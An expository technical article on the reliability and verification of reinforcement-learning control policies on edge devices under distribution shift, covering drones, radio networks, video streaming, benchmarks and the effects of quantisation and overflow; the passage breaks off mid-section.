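# Reliability and verification of reinforcement learning policies on edge devices under distribution shift

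## Reinforcement learning on small devices, and what can change after training

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program acts on a system, usually a simulated one, receives a score after each action, and adjusts itself to increase its total score. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does next. Policies are now mostly neural networks. Engineers have used them to control drones, robot joints and the equipment in mobile-phone masts, often on processors with less memory than a single photograph needs. Reliability here means that the policy keeps doing its job, and verification means showing that it does or finding out where it does not. Both become harder under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions that produced the training data and those the policy meets in use.

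### States, actions and rewards

At each step the system is in some state. The policy receives an observation, which may leave out part of the state, and picks an action. The system then moves to a new state, and a scoring rule written by the designer returns a number, the reward. The transition probabilities, p(s′ | s, a), give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The standard formulation, the Markov decision process, assumes that the present state and action settle these chances without help from earlier history. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

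G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, illustrates these terms. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained policies to return a quadrotor to a target point and keep it there. The state consists of the drone's position, orientation, velocity, rate of rotation, previous command and motor speeds, plus any outside force such as wind. The observation omits the outside force and the motor speeds, which most real drones cannot measure. The action is four numbers, one command per motor. The reward at each step is 1.5 points minus the distance from the target, a penalty for facing the wrong way and the size of the change from the previous command. Flying out of bounds subtracts 100 points. With γ at 0.99, a drone that hovered perfectly forever would earn a discounted total of 1.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 150 points, and one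 that left the bounds at the first step would end near −100. The discount applies every hundredth of a second, so a reward one second away counts for about 37 per cent of one now.

A radio base station makes a different sort of decision, more than a thousand times a second. For each packet it sends to a phone, it chooses how densely to pack the bits, which engineers call link adaptation. Dense packing carries more data over a good channel but fails over a bad one. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (Khosravi, Demirel and colleagues, 2025) treats the life of one packet as an episode, which ends when the phone receives the packet or the station stops retrying. The action is one of 28 standard combinations of signal format and error-correcting code. The policy's inputs are the phone's reports on channel quality, the acknowledgements of earlier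 transmissions, and slower-changing facts such as antenna type and transmit power. The reward for a delivered packet is its spectral efficiency, the data delivered for the bandwidth used, and a failed attempt brings a penalty that grows with each retry. In simulated test cells, the large network that these Ericsson researchers trained gave the average user 12 per cent more throughput than the method in use today.

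In both machines the policy and the physical system form a closed loop, because each action changes the next observation. A program that sorts photographs does not affect the next photograph. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) conclude in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that small errors can compound in a closed loop, so a policy that withstands disturbance at each step may still reach an unsafe state after many steps.

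Learning normally stops before the device is deployed. Trial and error on a live phone network can degrade the service, as Khosravi and colleagues note, and on a drone it causes crashes. Engineers therefore train on larger computers, freeze the policy network's parameters and copy them to the device. Eschmann and colleagues spent about 34 hours on a laptop training 1,000 networks for 1,000 simulated drones, and another two hours condensing them into one network of 2,084 parameters. These parameters don't change in flight. The network has a short memory of sixteen values, updated at every step, that lets it respond to the particular drone it is flying, but the rule for using that memory is also fixed.

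### Why the policy runs on the device

An edge device is a computer in or near the machine it controls, with limited memory, power and connectivity. *RFC 9556*, an Internet research document by Hong, Hong and colleagues, uses the term more broadly for any computing resource between the source of the data and the cloud, which would include a server in a factory basement. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) uses it for analysis on the device that gathers the data, with autonomous drones among its examples. The narrower sense is the relevant one for control.

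Response time is the plainest reason to compute locally. Link adaptation typically has less than ten microseconds, according to Khosravi and colleagues. Light travels three kilometres in that time, so a data centre more than 1.5 kilometres away could not return an answer in time even if it computed instantly. A quadrotor can wait longer, but Hong and colleagues list drones among the systems with intermittent connections, and a drone has to stay in the air even when it loses its link. Computing locally can also save energy. *Future of Edge AI in biodiversity monitoring* (2026) notes that sending data in wireless sensor networks often uses more energy than computing does. Privacy matters more for household data than for rotor commands. Hong and colleagues give the example of electricity-meter readings, from which an outsider can infer a household's employment and income.

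A policy that runs on the device has to fit on a small computer. Existing base stations often run at full capacity, and Khosravi and colleagues estimate that in many cases they have room for a learned model of no more than a few tens of kilobytes. Working control policies can be that small. *REFLEX* (2026) mentions a 5,000-parameter policy that makes 500 decisions a second on the Crazyflie, a research drone of about 35 grams. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) reports forty even smaller networks, some for balancing a pole on a cart and some for flying a quadrotor. They took up 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes on a 128 MHz microcontroller, and each decision needed 10 to 259 microseconds and at most 3.67 microjoules. Cao, Curcio and colleagues found these networks with an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the parameters and moves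 towards those that score better. The standard reinforcement learning they ran for comparison produced no quadrotor policy of this size that passed their safety check.

### Five places where a change can enter

The thousands of cells in a mobile network differ in antennas, surroundings and traffic, and the vendor that trains the policy may have no access to data from them. Demirel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks*, consider retraining for every difference too costly. The same frozen policy then has to work in conditions that its training did not cover.

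"The conditions changed" is too vague to test, however. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, make it precise by taking apart a single step of the loop. With o for the observation and r for the reward, the probability of everything that happens in the step is a product of five factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

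The factors follow the order of events. A state occurs, a sensor turns it into an observation, the policy turns the observation into an action, physics produces the next state, and the scoring rule produces the reward. The first factor is a separate source of change only at the start of an episode, when the drone's initial state is set, because each later state results from the previous step. A distribution shift is a difference in the whole product between two situations with the same policy parameters, and it requires a change in at least one of the five mechanisms behind the factors.

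| What changes | Quadrotor | Radio network |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | Launch from a moving boat, faster than any start in training | A new site whose cell is wider than any in the simulator |
| Observation mechanism | A drifting gyroscope | A phone model that reports channel quality late |
| Policy implementation | Network weights rounded to 8-bit integers | Connections removed to fit an old processor |
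| Transition dynamics | A worn motor that gives less thrust for the same command | A new mast nearby whose interference spoils more packets |
| Reward mechanism | The owner now values battery life above a steady position | The operator now tolerates fewer failed transmissions |

Wibowo and colleagues count compression as a change of policy implementation, but consider it a shift only if it alters the choice of actions. Their examples of implementation changes are "quantization, numerical precision, pruning, or hardware execution". Quantisation means storing and computing the network's numbers with few bits, and pruning means removing connections. Distillation, which trains a small network to copy a large one, is not among their examples. It fits the definition awkwardly because the copy has its own parameters, but the difference is slight in practice. Cao and colleagues group distillation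 with pruning and quantisation, and warn that compressing a network invalidates guarantees established for the original.

The boundary between implementation and dynamics is the point where the command leaves the policy. Wibowo and colleagues class noise added to an action after that point as a change of dynamics, and a worn motor belongs in the same category. Other boundaries depend on what the modeller includes in the state. Eschmann and colleagues keep a drone's mass, arm length and motor lag in a list of parameters outside the state, so a heavier drone means different dynamics. If the state included mass, the same drone would instead have a different initial state. Delays are even harder to classify. A late velocity reading depends on where the drone was some milliseconds ago, and p(o | s) can account for that only if the state includes the recent past. Eschmann and colleagues attribute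 a large part of their sim-to-real gap, the difference between the simulator and the physical drone, to delays in the firmware and the systems around the policy. The five headings work better as a list of things to check than as a classification that assigns each fault to a single heading.

A change in the reward mechanism does not affect how a frozen policy behaves, because the network does not use the reward to choose actions. A new service target, for example, changes only the standard for judging whether that behaviour is a failure.

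Wibowo and colleagues, however, see a shift only when the rule behind the variation changes. Obstacles that always move one cell per step produce a different scene every time without any shift, but changing the rule to moves of two cells would be one. A shift can also be invisible in the observations. In their example, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the side correctly. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored, so "left" still appears 70 per cent of the time. The starting probabilities and the camera have both changed, but the images may reveal neither change until the agent moves and the view changes in the wrong direction.

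### Before use, or during it

Changes also differ in when they occur. Some are present when the device is switched on. A drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12 is out of distribution (OOD) before take-off if training only covered ratios up to 5. Others occur during use, such as when a propeller chips, a concert fills a quiet mobile network cell with phones, or a hard collision corrupts a drone's position and velocity estimates. *REFLEX* points out that existing on-board policies depend on these estimates. Wibowo and colleagues call the first case the OOD regime and the second the non-stationary regime, and they allow for a combination. Edge devices are prone to the combination because they already differ from the simulator when the policy is deployed, and they change further as they age.

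In their own experiments on changes during use, the policy kept learning after the change. A frozen network cannot recover that way, so the recoveries they measured do not apply to it. Tests before deployment can expose a mismatch with training, but detecting a later change requires monitoring the running system. Demirel and colleagues suggest giving that task to the local nodes that execute the model.

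Wibowo and colleagues also sorted eleven published studies by the changes their experiments introduced. All eleven changed the initial states, the dynamics or both, and one also changed the reward. None tested a shift in the observation mechanism or the policy implementation. Wibowo and colleagues chose the studies as illustrations and do not suggest that the wider literature lacks such tests. Tests of observation shifts clearly exist, because the benchmarks discussed in the same paper include moved cameras and noisy sensor readings. The paper covers policy implementation less thoroughly. Its one experiment, in a small grid world, rounds the scores the network uses to pick an action but leaves the weights unchanged, which is a much smaller change than running the whole network in 8-bit arithmetic. This is limited evidence for edge deployment, where a policy may switch from perfect simulator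 readings to real sensors and to lower-precision arithmetic at the same time.

### Proving, estimating, detecting and containing failures

A proof shows that no case in a stated set breaks a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A case may be a single decision or a whole journey. For a single decision, Marzari and colleagues use the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, and ask whether any sensor noise within a given bound could make the policy choose "forward". If the case is a whole journey, the proof requires a model of the physical system as well as the network.

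Estimation gives only a failure rate. Cao and colleagues simulated randomly drawn scenarios and established, with 99 per cent confidence, that at most 1 per cent of such scenarios violate the safety limits or fall short of the promised performance.

Detection relies on a monitor that raises an alarm during use when observations or behaviour stop resembling those of training. Because an alarm alone does not prevent unsafe actions, containment adds either a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes it if it would be unsafe, or a simpler fallback controller, which takes over.

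A worn motor affects each of these differently. A proof about the network's outputs still holds, because it doesn't depend on the motor. A proof about whole flights no longer applies if it assumed full thrust, and the 1 per cent figure applies only to the drone as it was before the wear. A detector that compares commands with the resulting acceleration may detect the wear, but one that looks for strange camera images is very unlikely to. A safety filter that predicts the next second from the old thrust figures may allow a climb that the motor can no longer deliver.

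## How changed conditions make a learned policy fail

When a motor wears, the policy's usual commands have a different effect, and the drone can soon reach states it never reached in training. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists both distribution shift and compounding errors among the factors that undermine learned robot policies in use. They often occur together, because small errors made by a changed machine lead to unfamiliar states, where the policy makes larger errors.

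### Where training leaves the output open

Training adjusts a network's parameters according to what happened in the states it visited. Nothing checks the output for other inputs. Suppose that a drone's training covered sinking speeds up to 2 metres per second, and that the network has to turn the sinking speed v into extra thrust. One network might compute 0.5v. Another might compute

0.5v + 2 · max(0, v − 2)

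The max(0, …) term is a rectified linear unit, a common building block of neural networks. It contributes nothing until v exceeds 2, so both networks act identically throughout training and earn the same reward. But at 4 metres per second, one adds 2 units of thrust and the other adds 6. The network that training produces can depend on chance factors, such as the random numbers it started from.

A learned policy can handle some unfamiliar conditions well and fail under others. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) reports both outcomes for controllers that decide how many copies of a server program to run. One controller learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy, on a load that wandered at random. Without retraining, it handled constant, periodic and steadily rising loads with no violations of the service target,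 but violations rose to 13.7 under bursty traffic and 19.1 under sudden surges. Soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also rewards varied actions, held violations to 8.1 on bursty traffic but generally kept more copies running.

A tuned rule based only on current processor use beat many of the learned controllers after the shift. According to the paper, the rule does not overfit because it never trained on any particular traffic. It was still tuned, however, and a change in how processor use relates to response time could make it fail too.

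### How small errors build up

Let e be a drone's distance from its intended path. At each step the policy's correction leaves a fraction a of that distance, and a fresh error d comes on top:

eₜ₊₁ = a · eₜ + d

Suppose each step multiplies a robot's distance from its intended path by a and then adds d. If a is below 1, the distance settles at d / (1 − a), which is 10 centimetres when d is 1 centimetre and a is 0.9. If a heavier payload weakens the corrections and raises a to 0.99, the distance settles at 1 metre. If a is above 1, the distance keeps growing. With a at 1.02 and the same d, a robot that starts on the path is more than three metres away after 100 steps.

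In a real drone, a varies with the state. Once the drone drifts beyond the states it was trained on, the network's correction may be too weak or point the wrong way. The policy is then least dependable when the error is largest. A well-trained policy also tends to avoid bad states during training, so it gets little experience of recovering from them.

Wibowo and colleagues describe a mismatch that can arise even when the environment stays the same. A policy trained on a fixed set of recordings may choose actions that the recordings hardly cover, and those actions then lead it into states outside the data. Training in a simulator avoids much of this problem because the policy gathers data wherever its actions lead, but that data reflects only the simulator's physics.

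The cost becomes large when an error cannot be undone. Take a policy that earns 1 point per step indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.99. Its value, the expected discounted total, is

V = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

Now suppose that a shift adds a 1 per cent chance at each step of a failure that ends all further reward. The next step counts only if the machine survives to reach it, so the discount and the survival probability multiply:

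V = 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50

The policy performs as well as before at every step while the machine is running, but its value has halved. After 100 steps, only 37 per cent of such machines are still running.

### Changes the sensors do not show

The right action can change while the observations still look normal. A 1-kilogram drone needs 9.8 newtons of thrust to hover. With an extra 200 grams on board it needs about 11.8, but when it is level and motionless at its target, its readings of position, orientation and speed are the same as before. A policy without memory therefore still commands 9.8 newtons, and the drone sinks. If the policy adds 4 newtons for each metre of height lost, the drone comes to rest half a metre too low. Every reading during the descent may lie within the range of the training data.

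Friction on a robot joint can also change without appearing directly in the policy's inputs, and so can many conditions in a communications network. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists traffic, applications, firmware, radio conditions and the operator's own rules among the things that can make a network policy fail after good results in simulation. Memory helps because the effects of earlier commands reveal something about the hidden variable. The quadrotor network of Eschmann and colleagues keeps sixteen remembered values for this purpose, but they help only if training included enough variation in weight for the network to learn what a slow response to thrust implies.

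### A cue that coincided with the goal

A policy can also fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. This can happen when the intended goal always occurs together with something else during training, so the reward is the same whichever one the policy tracks. If the two separate after deployment, the policy may pursue the wrong one. In the standard example, the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin was placed elsewhere, agents that had learned to reach it there often ran past it to the end of the level.

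A controller with a few thousand parameters has no goal in the everyday sense, and "goal" here means only the regularity its behaviour follows. A base station could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose that in the simulated cells, phones with a strong signal also had little interference. A policy could then earn full reward by packing bits densely whenever the signal was strong. If a new mast nearby gave some phones both a strong signal and heavy interference, a frozen policy would keep choosing dense packing while packets failed, because it could not learn from the failures.

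### Experiments that change one thing at a time

Wibowo and colleagues compared the effects of the five sources of shift in a 30-by-30 grid, where an agent that could see only its surroundings had to reach a target among ten obstacles. They trained agents with three algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO. DQN learns a score for each action from stored experience and picks the highest-scoring one. A2C and PPO adjust the probabilities of actions directly, using fresh experience. After 250 episodes the researchers changed one component and continued training for another 150. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs, for the 50 episodes before the change and the 150 after it.

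| Condition | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 95.8 | 81.3 | 73.3 |
| View displaced by one cell in both directions | 44.0 | 55.6 | 75.6 |
| Obstacles begin to move | 80.4 | 58.5 | 45.8 |
| Start on the right side instead of the bottom | 55.3 | 72.4 | 59.3 |
| Action scores rounded | 86.7 | 82.0 | 80.7 |
| Reward values changed | 74.7 | 62.6 | 67.9 |

DQN was the best of the three algorithms before the change, but moving the view reversed the ranking completely and left DQN last. Moving obstacles did not alter the original ranking, and A2C did best from the new starting side. The best algorithm therefore depended on which change was tested. The researchers warn that results varied widely between runs and that several of the differences are small by comparison. PPO was still improving when the change came, which helps explain how its success rate could rise after the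 view moved.

The first episode after the change best indicates how a frozen policy would perform, since the network had not yet learned from the new conditions. The published success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so one failure can lower it by at most two percentage points. With the new starting side, DQN's average fell by the full two points, so all five runs failed that episode. Five episodes are very little evidence, but they suggest that the averages in the table understate the initial drop in performance.

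Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed results from RL-ViGen, a benchmark that tests frozen policies on changed camera images. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, a method called PIE-G succeeded about 86 per cent of the time in training, but only 56 per cent with the harder moving backgrounds and 16 per cent with the larger camera movements. SGQN started at about 89 per cent and fell further with the moving backgrounds, to 32 per cent, than with the camera movements, to 51 per cent. A third method, VRL3, dropped from about 90 per cent to zero when the colours of the scene changed, even in the easy version. The training figures are approximate because the researchers read them off published graphs.

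*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test bed with more than sixty simulated tasks, including walking robots, robot arms and teams of agents. It can disturb the policy's observations, its actions or the environment itself. The disturbances can be random or chosen to do harm, and can occur at every step or only occasionally. The performance of both PPO and SAC fell quickly as noise increased, and even faster when they had been trained without noise.

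In the benchmark, PPO scored 5,751 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, without noise. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to the observations cut the score to 901, a loss of 84 per cent. Adding the same amount of noise to the actions cut it to 3,790, a loss of 34 per cent. The same standard deviation does not make the two disturbances equally severe, because observations and motor commands have different scales. The noise is also redrawn at each step, so it partly averages out, whereas a biased gyroscope or a worn motor causes an error in the same direction every time.

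Methods designed for robustness also had trouble. One, OMPO, did significantly worse when gravity and wind varied for a four-legged robot and when a hopping robot's torso and foot changed length, even though it had trained with these changes. In another test, Gu and colleagues varied an object's colour and position together, which resembles the conditions for learning a misleading cue. One method, RSC, kept its reward stable, while two others did less well. However, colour and position stayed linked throughout, so the test does not show what happens when that link breaks.

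Gu and colleagues also used a language model to choose false observations for a PPO policy, based on the task, the current state and the reward. These observations hurt the policy's performance more than uniform random noise of the same range. A policy can therefore pass a test with random noise and still fail under a less common disturbance of the same size.

### A field trial with video streaming

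Simulated tests cover only the disturbances that somebody thought to program. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) reports an early large trial on a real network, which compared learned and conventional controllers in 2019 on Puffer, a public website that streams live television. Such a service cuts video into short chunks and stores each at several levels of compression. A controller picks which version of the next chunk to send. If that version is too large for the connection, the viewer's buffer runs empty and the picture stalls.

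The Puffer video-streaming trial compared several controllers, including Pensieve, which was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, and a simple rule based on how full the buffer is. Puffer assigned sessions at random, without telling the viewers, and the main comparison covered 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of viewing. Pensieve's viewers spent 0.17 per cent of the time with a stalled picture, against 0.19 per cent under the simple rule, a difference too small for the trial to distinguish from chance. Pensieve's picture quality was lower, at 16.26 decibels against 16.56 on a scale that compares the compressed picture with the original. Its developers had earlier reported gains of 12 to 25 per cent over existing methods.

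Distribution shift only partly explains Pensieve's performance in the Puffer trial. Pensieve was designed to achieve a high data rate, but the trial measured picture quality. Pensieve also received less information about each chunk than its rivals did. Yan and colleagues retrained one algorithm on network speeds recorded by Puffer, and the results hardly changed. Speed recordings don't fully capture how a network responds to the controller's choices.

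The clearest evidence on training conditions comes from Fugu, the researchers' own system. Its network only predicts how long a chunk will take to arrive, and a conventional controller uses the prediction to choose. When trained on data from Puffer, Fugu beat the simple rule on both counts, with 0.13 per cent stalled and 16.64 decibels. In the earlier version of the paper, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) also trained the same design in an emulator, which replays recorded speeds to a real video player. They called that version's performance on the real network "horrible", and it did worse than every other controller in the trial. Fugu's predictor learns from recorded examples rather than by trial and error, so it isn't a reinforcement learning policy. Yan and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning is even more vulnerable to a mismatch between training and real conditions, because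 it needs an environment that reacts to each decision, and nobody can yet simulate the Internet faithfully.

All these controllers ran on Puffer's server, so the trial tested changed conditions without the limits of a small device. The trial is also seven years old, but newer streaming controllers still lose performance when conditions worsen. *NetRL* (2026) tests a frozen learned model on two sets of harder simulated network traces. The model and all its competitors scored lower on these traces, including BOLA, a fixed rule that fell from 0.72 to 0.42 and 0.56. Part of any such drop may reflect a harder task, and the learned model still scored highest. It has not yet run on a real network.

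*Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (2026) finds that current evidence is insufficient to tell whether learning helps manage cloud services. It recommends comparing learned controllers with the ones companies use, under the disturbances that occur in real operation.

### Why a good average can hide rare failures

The worked example above also shows why training can overlook a dangerous policy. At 100 decisions a second, a 1 per cent chance of failure per step makes a drone crash after one second on average, but reduces the policy's value only by half. Rarer failures barely change the value.

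| Chance of failure per step | Value | Average time to failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | Never |
| 1 in 100 | 50.3 | 1 second |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99 | 2 hours 47 minutes |

Policies with values of 99.0 and 99.99 would look alike on a training graph, although the first crashes a hundred times as often. Adding a 100-point penalty for a crash, as Eschmann and colleagues did in their quadrotor training, would lower the first policy's value only to about 98. Ordinary variation between training runs can hide a difference of that size.

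Averaging over different conditions can also hide failures. Yan and colleagues found that only 4 per cent of the streams in the Puffer trial stalled, and that slow connections accounted for about 15 per cent of viewing time but more than four fifths of the stalls. A controller could get worse on those connections and still improve its average by sending slightly better pictures to everyone else.

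Rare conditions also get less training. Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plume*, examined eight months of Puffer recordings. Fewer than 20 per cent came from slow connections, and only 4 per cent of those contained a stall, so fewer than one recording in a hundred showed a slow connection stalling. Random sampling trains the controller mostly on fast connections, and its parameters end up suited to them. In a simplified simulator, controllers trained mainly on fast connections did much worse on slow ones than controllers whose training included many slow examples.

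Plume sorts the recordings into groups and draws more often from those that random sampling underrepresents. Patel and colleagues used it to train Gelato, a reinforcement learning controller, in simulation on recordings from April and May 2021. Gelato then ran live on Puffer from October 2022 to October 2023. It had 81 per cent less stalling than the simple buffer rule and 78 per cent less than a version of Fugu trained in February 2019, with better picture quality than either. It also had 75 per cent less stalling than CausalSim, a conventional controller tuned in simulation, while a version of Gelato trained on randomly sampled recordings had 45 per cent less than CausalSim.

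This is strong evidence that the 2019 trial's results do not apply to reinforcement learning in general. Even the version trained with random sampling did well, so better sampling cannot explain all of the improvement over Pensieve. However, Gelato's training recordings came from the same website as its later viewers, which kept the shift modest.

### Policies that transfer without retraining

Policies do not always become obsolete with age. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024) compares the February 2019 version of Fugu, which was never retrained, with the main version, which was retrained every day, over almost three years. Daily retraining improved picture quality by 0.17 per cent and reduced stalling by 4.17 per cent. Changes in devices and viewers over that period evidently had little effect on the predictor's performance. Fugu also gave learning a limited role. *A Survey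 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that commercial systems similarly use reinforcement learning for only a narrow part of the decision and keep the existing controller around it.

Some policies trained in simulation work on physical machines without further training. A quadrotor network by Eschmann and colleagues flew ten real drones weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms. However, a verified quadrotor policy from other work has crashed.

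*CALF* (2026) reports a smaller example in which a policy balanced a pole on a cart while exchanging data over a network. Over poor real Wi-Fi, policies trained without network effects lost roughly four fifths of their score, while those trained with simulated network effects lost 20.6 per cent. Over a real wired connection, the latter scored 458 out of 500, close to the 472 they had reached on the simulated network. The simulation matched the wired connection more closely than the poor Wi-Fi.

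## What compression, integer arithmetic and delay do to a policy

A policy can behave differently once engineers have fitted it onto a small device. Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits, and the simulator waits for each decision. The device may have to work with small integers and meet a deadline. The network may then choose a different action, or the right action may come too late.

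### Scale, rounding and clipping

Quantisation replaces each number x in a network with a small integer q. With 8 bits, the integers run from −128 to 127, and a scale s sets the range of values they represent:

q = clip(round(128 · x / s), −128, 127)

The integer q represents the value q · s / 128. Rounding moves x to the nearest multiple of the step, s / 128. Clipping replaces any value outside the range with the range's nearest endpoint.

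Some policies compute a score for each available action and take the action with the highest score. If the scores range from −8 to 8, the rounding step is 0.0625. Scores of 1.04 and 1.05 both become 1.0625, and the program's tie-breaking rule picks the action, often the first in the list. A single tie does little harm because the two actions had nearly equal scores, but frequent ties are more serious. At 100 decisions a second, one action hardly affects the expected return, so the scores may stay within a step of each other for long periods. If the first action in the list is "turn left", the machine may then keep turning left.

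Rounding the final scores can create ties between actions but cannot reverse their order. Rounding inside the network can reverse it, because it changes each score by a different amount. When Wibowo and colleagues rounded the final scores in their grid world, DQN's success rate changed little at first and declined later, as training continued. A frozen policy would not undergo that further training.

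Clipping matters most under distribution shift. Suppose engineers choose an input range of −4 to 4 because the training data fell within it. The step is 0.03125, and the largest representable value is 127 steps, or 3.97. Readings of 6 and 9 both become 3.97, so the policy responds identically to a moderate shift and a large one. A monitor can distinguish them only if it receives the readings before clipping. A range of −16 to 16 would preserve the difference, but each step would be four times as large.

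Clipping can also limit the damage. In the earlier example of the sinking drone, clipping the input at 2 metres per second would make both networks add 1 unit of thrust at any higher speed. That may be too little for a fast descent, but it is a response that occurred in training.

### Overflow

On some hardware, a result too large for its integer format wraps round to the other end of the range instead of being clipped, so in 8 bits 127 + 1 gives −128. With the input range of −4 to 4, a reading of 6 would become −2 and a reading of 9 would become 1.

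Sums inside the network can overflow even when every input fits. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products. A signed 16-bit sum can hold at most 32,767. If an input and its weight are both 127, their product is 16,129, so the sum has room for two such products. A third brings the true total to 48,387, which wraps to −17,149. Designers therefore usually give these sums 32 bits, which is ample for a small policy.

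Hamadouche and Hussain (2026), in *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic*, measured the effect of wrapping on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Its accuracy fell from 89.2 per cent at full precision to 74.8 per cent after conversion to 8 bits, although only 0.8 per cent of its internal values overflowed. Using 12 bits raised accuracy only to 75.4 per cent, because the extra bits made the steps finer without widening the range. Retraining with wrapping in place left accuracy near the 10 per cent expected from guessing. When they also shrank internal values that grew too large, the retrained 12-bit network reached 86.6 per cent.

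A digit classifier has no closed loop, so these figures do not predict how often a controller would fail. But the mechanism applies to any network, and in a controller a wrapped value could reverse a motor command. Unfamiliar inputs can also produce larger internal values than any in training, so a policy could pass every test in normal conditions and first overflow during a shift.

### Training with the rounding in place

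Post-training quantisation converts a trained network to lower precision, using sample data to choose the scales. Quantisation-aware training includes the rounding from the start, so the parameters adapt to it. However, a rounded value stays constant between steps, so its slope there is zero and training has no direction in which to adjust the parameters. The usual solution is to round when computing an action but ignore the rounding when computing the adjustments.

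In *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) used quantisation-aware training to produce policies for five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. For each robot, they looked for the smallest policy that matched a full-precision one with 256 neurons per hidden layer. They then compiled the selected policies for a low-cost FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. The table shows these policies, all trained with SAC.

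| Robot | Full-precision return | Neurons per hidden layer | Bits inside the network | Bits per input | Microseconds per action | Microjoules per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,300 ± 500 | 16 | 3 | 4 | 15.4 | 5.1 |
| Walker2d | 5,000 ± 400 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 162.2 | 28 |
| Ant | 5,100 ± 900 | 64 | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,100 ± 1,200 | 256 | 3 | 8 | 243.2 | 80 |
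| Hopper | 2,700 ± 700 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.065 |

Two or three bits allow only four or eight values per weight, so the results are remarkable, but the standard for a match was loose. A quantised policy qualified if its mean return was within one standard deviation of the full-precision mean, so a Hopper policy could lose a quarter of its score and still qualify. The time and energy figures exclude converting sensor readings to integers and the final step that produces the motor command.

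The inputs generally needed more bits than the rest of the network. On HalfCheetah, returns began to fall at 5 bits, even when only the inputs had reduced precision. Kresse and Lampert argue that coarse inputs make similar sensor states identical, and later layers cannot recover the difference. Inside the network, many neurons carry overlapping information, so an error in one matters less.

The quantised policies were also often more robust to noise. The researchers added random noise to the inputs, with a standard deviation of up to half the normal variation of each reading. At the higher noise levels, the quantised policies scored as well as the full-precision ones or better. This may be because rounding removes small disturbances, and training with rounding favours policies that respond similarly to neighbouring values. But four of the five quantised policies also had fewer neurons, so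 the comparison does not separate the effect of rounding from that of size. The test also did not cover constant errors such as sensor bias.

### A loss that normal tests can miss

Experiments with much larger policies suggest the opposite. *Think Before You Distill* (Ruan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied robot-arm policies that take camera images and written instructions as input and learned by imitating demonstrations. The researchers quantised the trained policies, then tested them in the usual simulated tasks and in versions with seven kinds of change, including moved cameras, different lighting and new starting positions. The table gives success rates in per cent.

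| Policy and quantisation method | Usual tasks, full precision | Usual tasks, quantised | Changed tasks, full precision | Changed tasks, quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.5, QuantVLA | 84.8 | 85.3 | 75.7 | 66.4 |
| GR00T-N1.5, HoloQ-VLA | 84.8 | 84.4 | 75.7 | 73.9 |
| π0.5, QuantVLA | 97.4 | 95.6 | 94.6 | 90.4 |
| π0.5, HoloQ-VLA | 97.5 | 97.8 | 94.5 | 91.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, QVLA | 80.6 | 68.4 | 74.2 | 63.6 |

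In four of the five cases, quantisation caused larger losses under changed conditions than under the usual ones. The first row is the most striking because the usual test showed no loss, but it is uncertain because the full-precision GR00T result varied by about 7 points between repeated evaluations. The π0.5 results varied by less than half a point, so its losses of 3 to 4 points are better established. The exception is OpenVLA-OFT, which already had a large loss in the usual test.

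These results are consistent with those of Kresse and Lampert, who trained small networks with the rounding in place and tested them only with noise. Neither experiment covers a small reinforcement learning policy that engineers quantise after training and then run on a machine with a worn motor or a heavier load.

### Trading precision for speed

On a slow processor, compression can improve control by letting the policy make decisions more often. *Control of Microrobots with Reinforcement Learning under On-Device Compute Constraints* (Liu, Viswanadha and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect in a four-legged robot less than a centimetre long. The robot's chip measures 2 by 3 millimetres and runs at 5 MHz, several hundred times slower than a laptop processor. The policy has 11,976 parameters, which need about 48 kilobytes at 32 bits each and 12 kilobytes at 8 bits.

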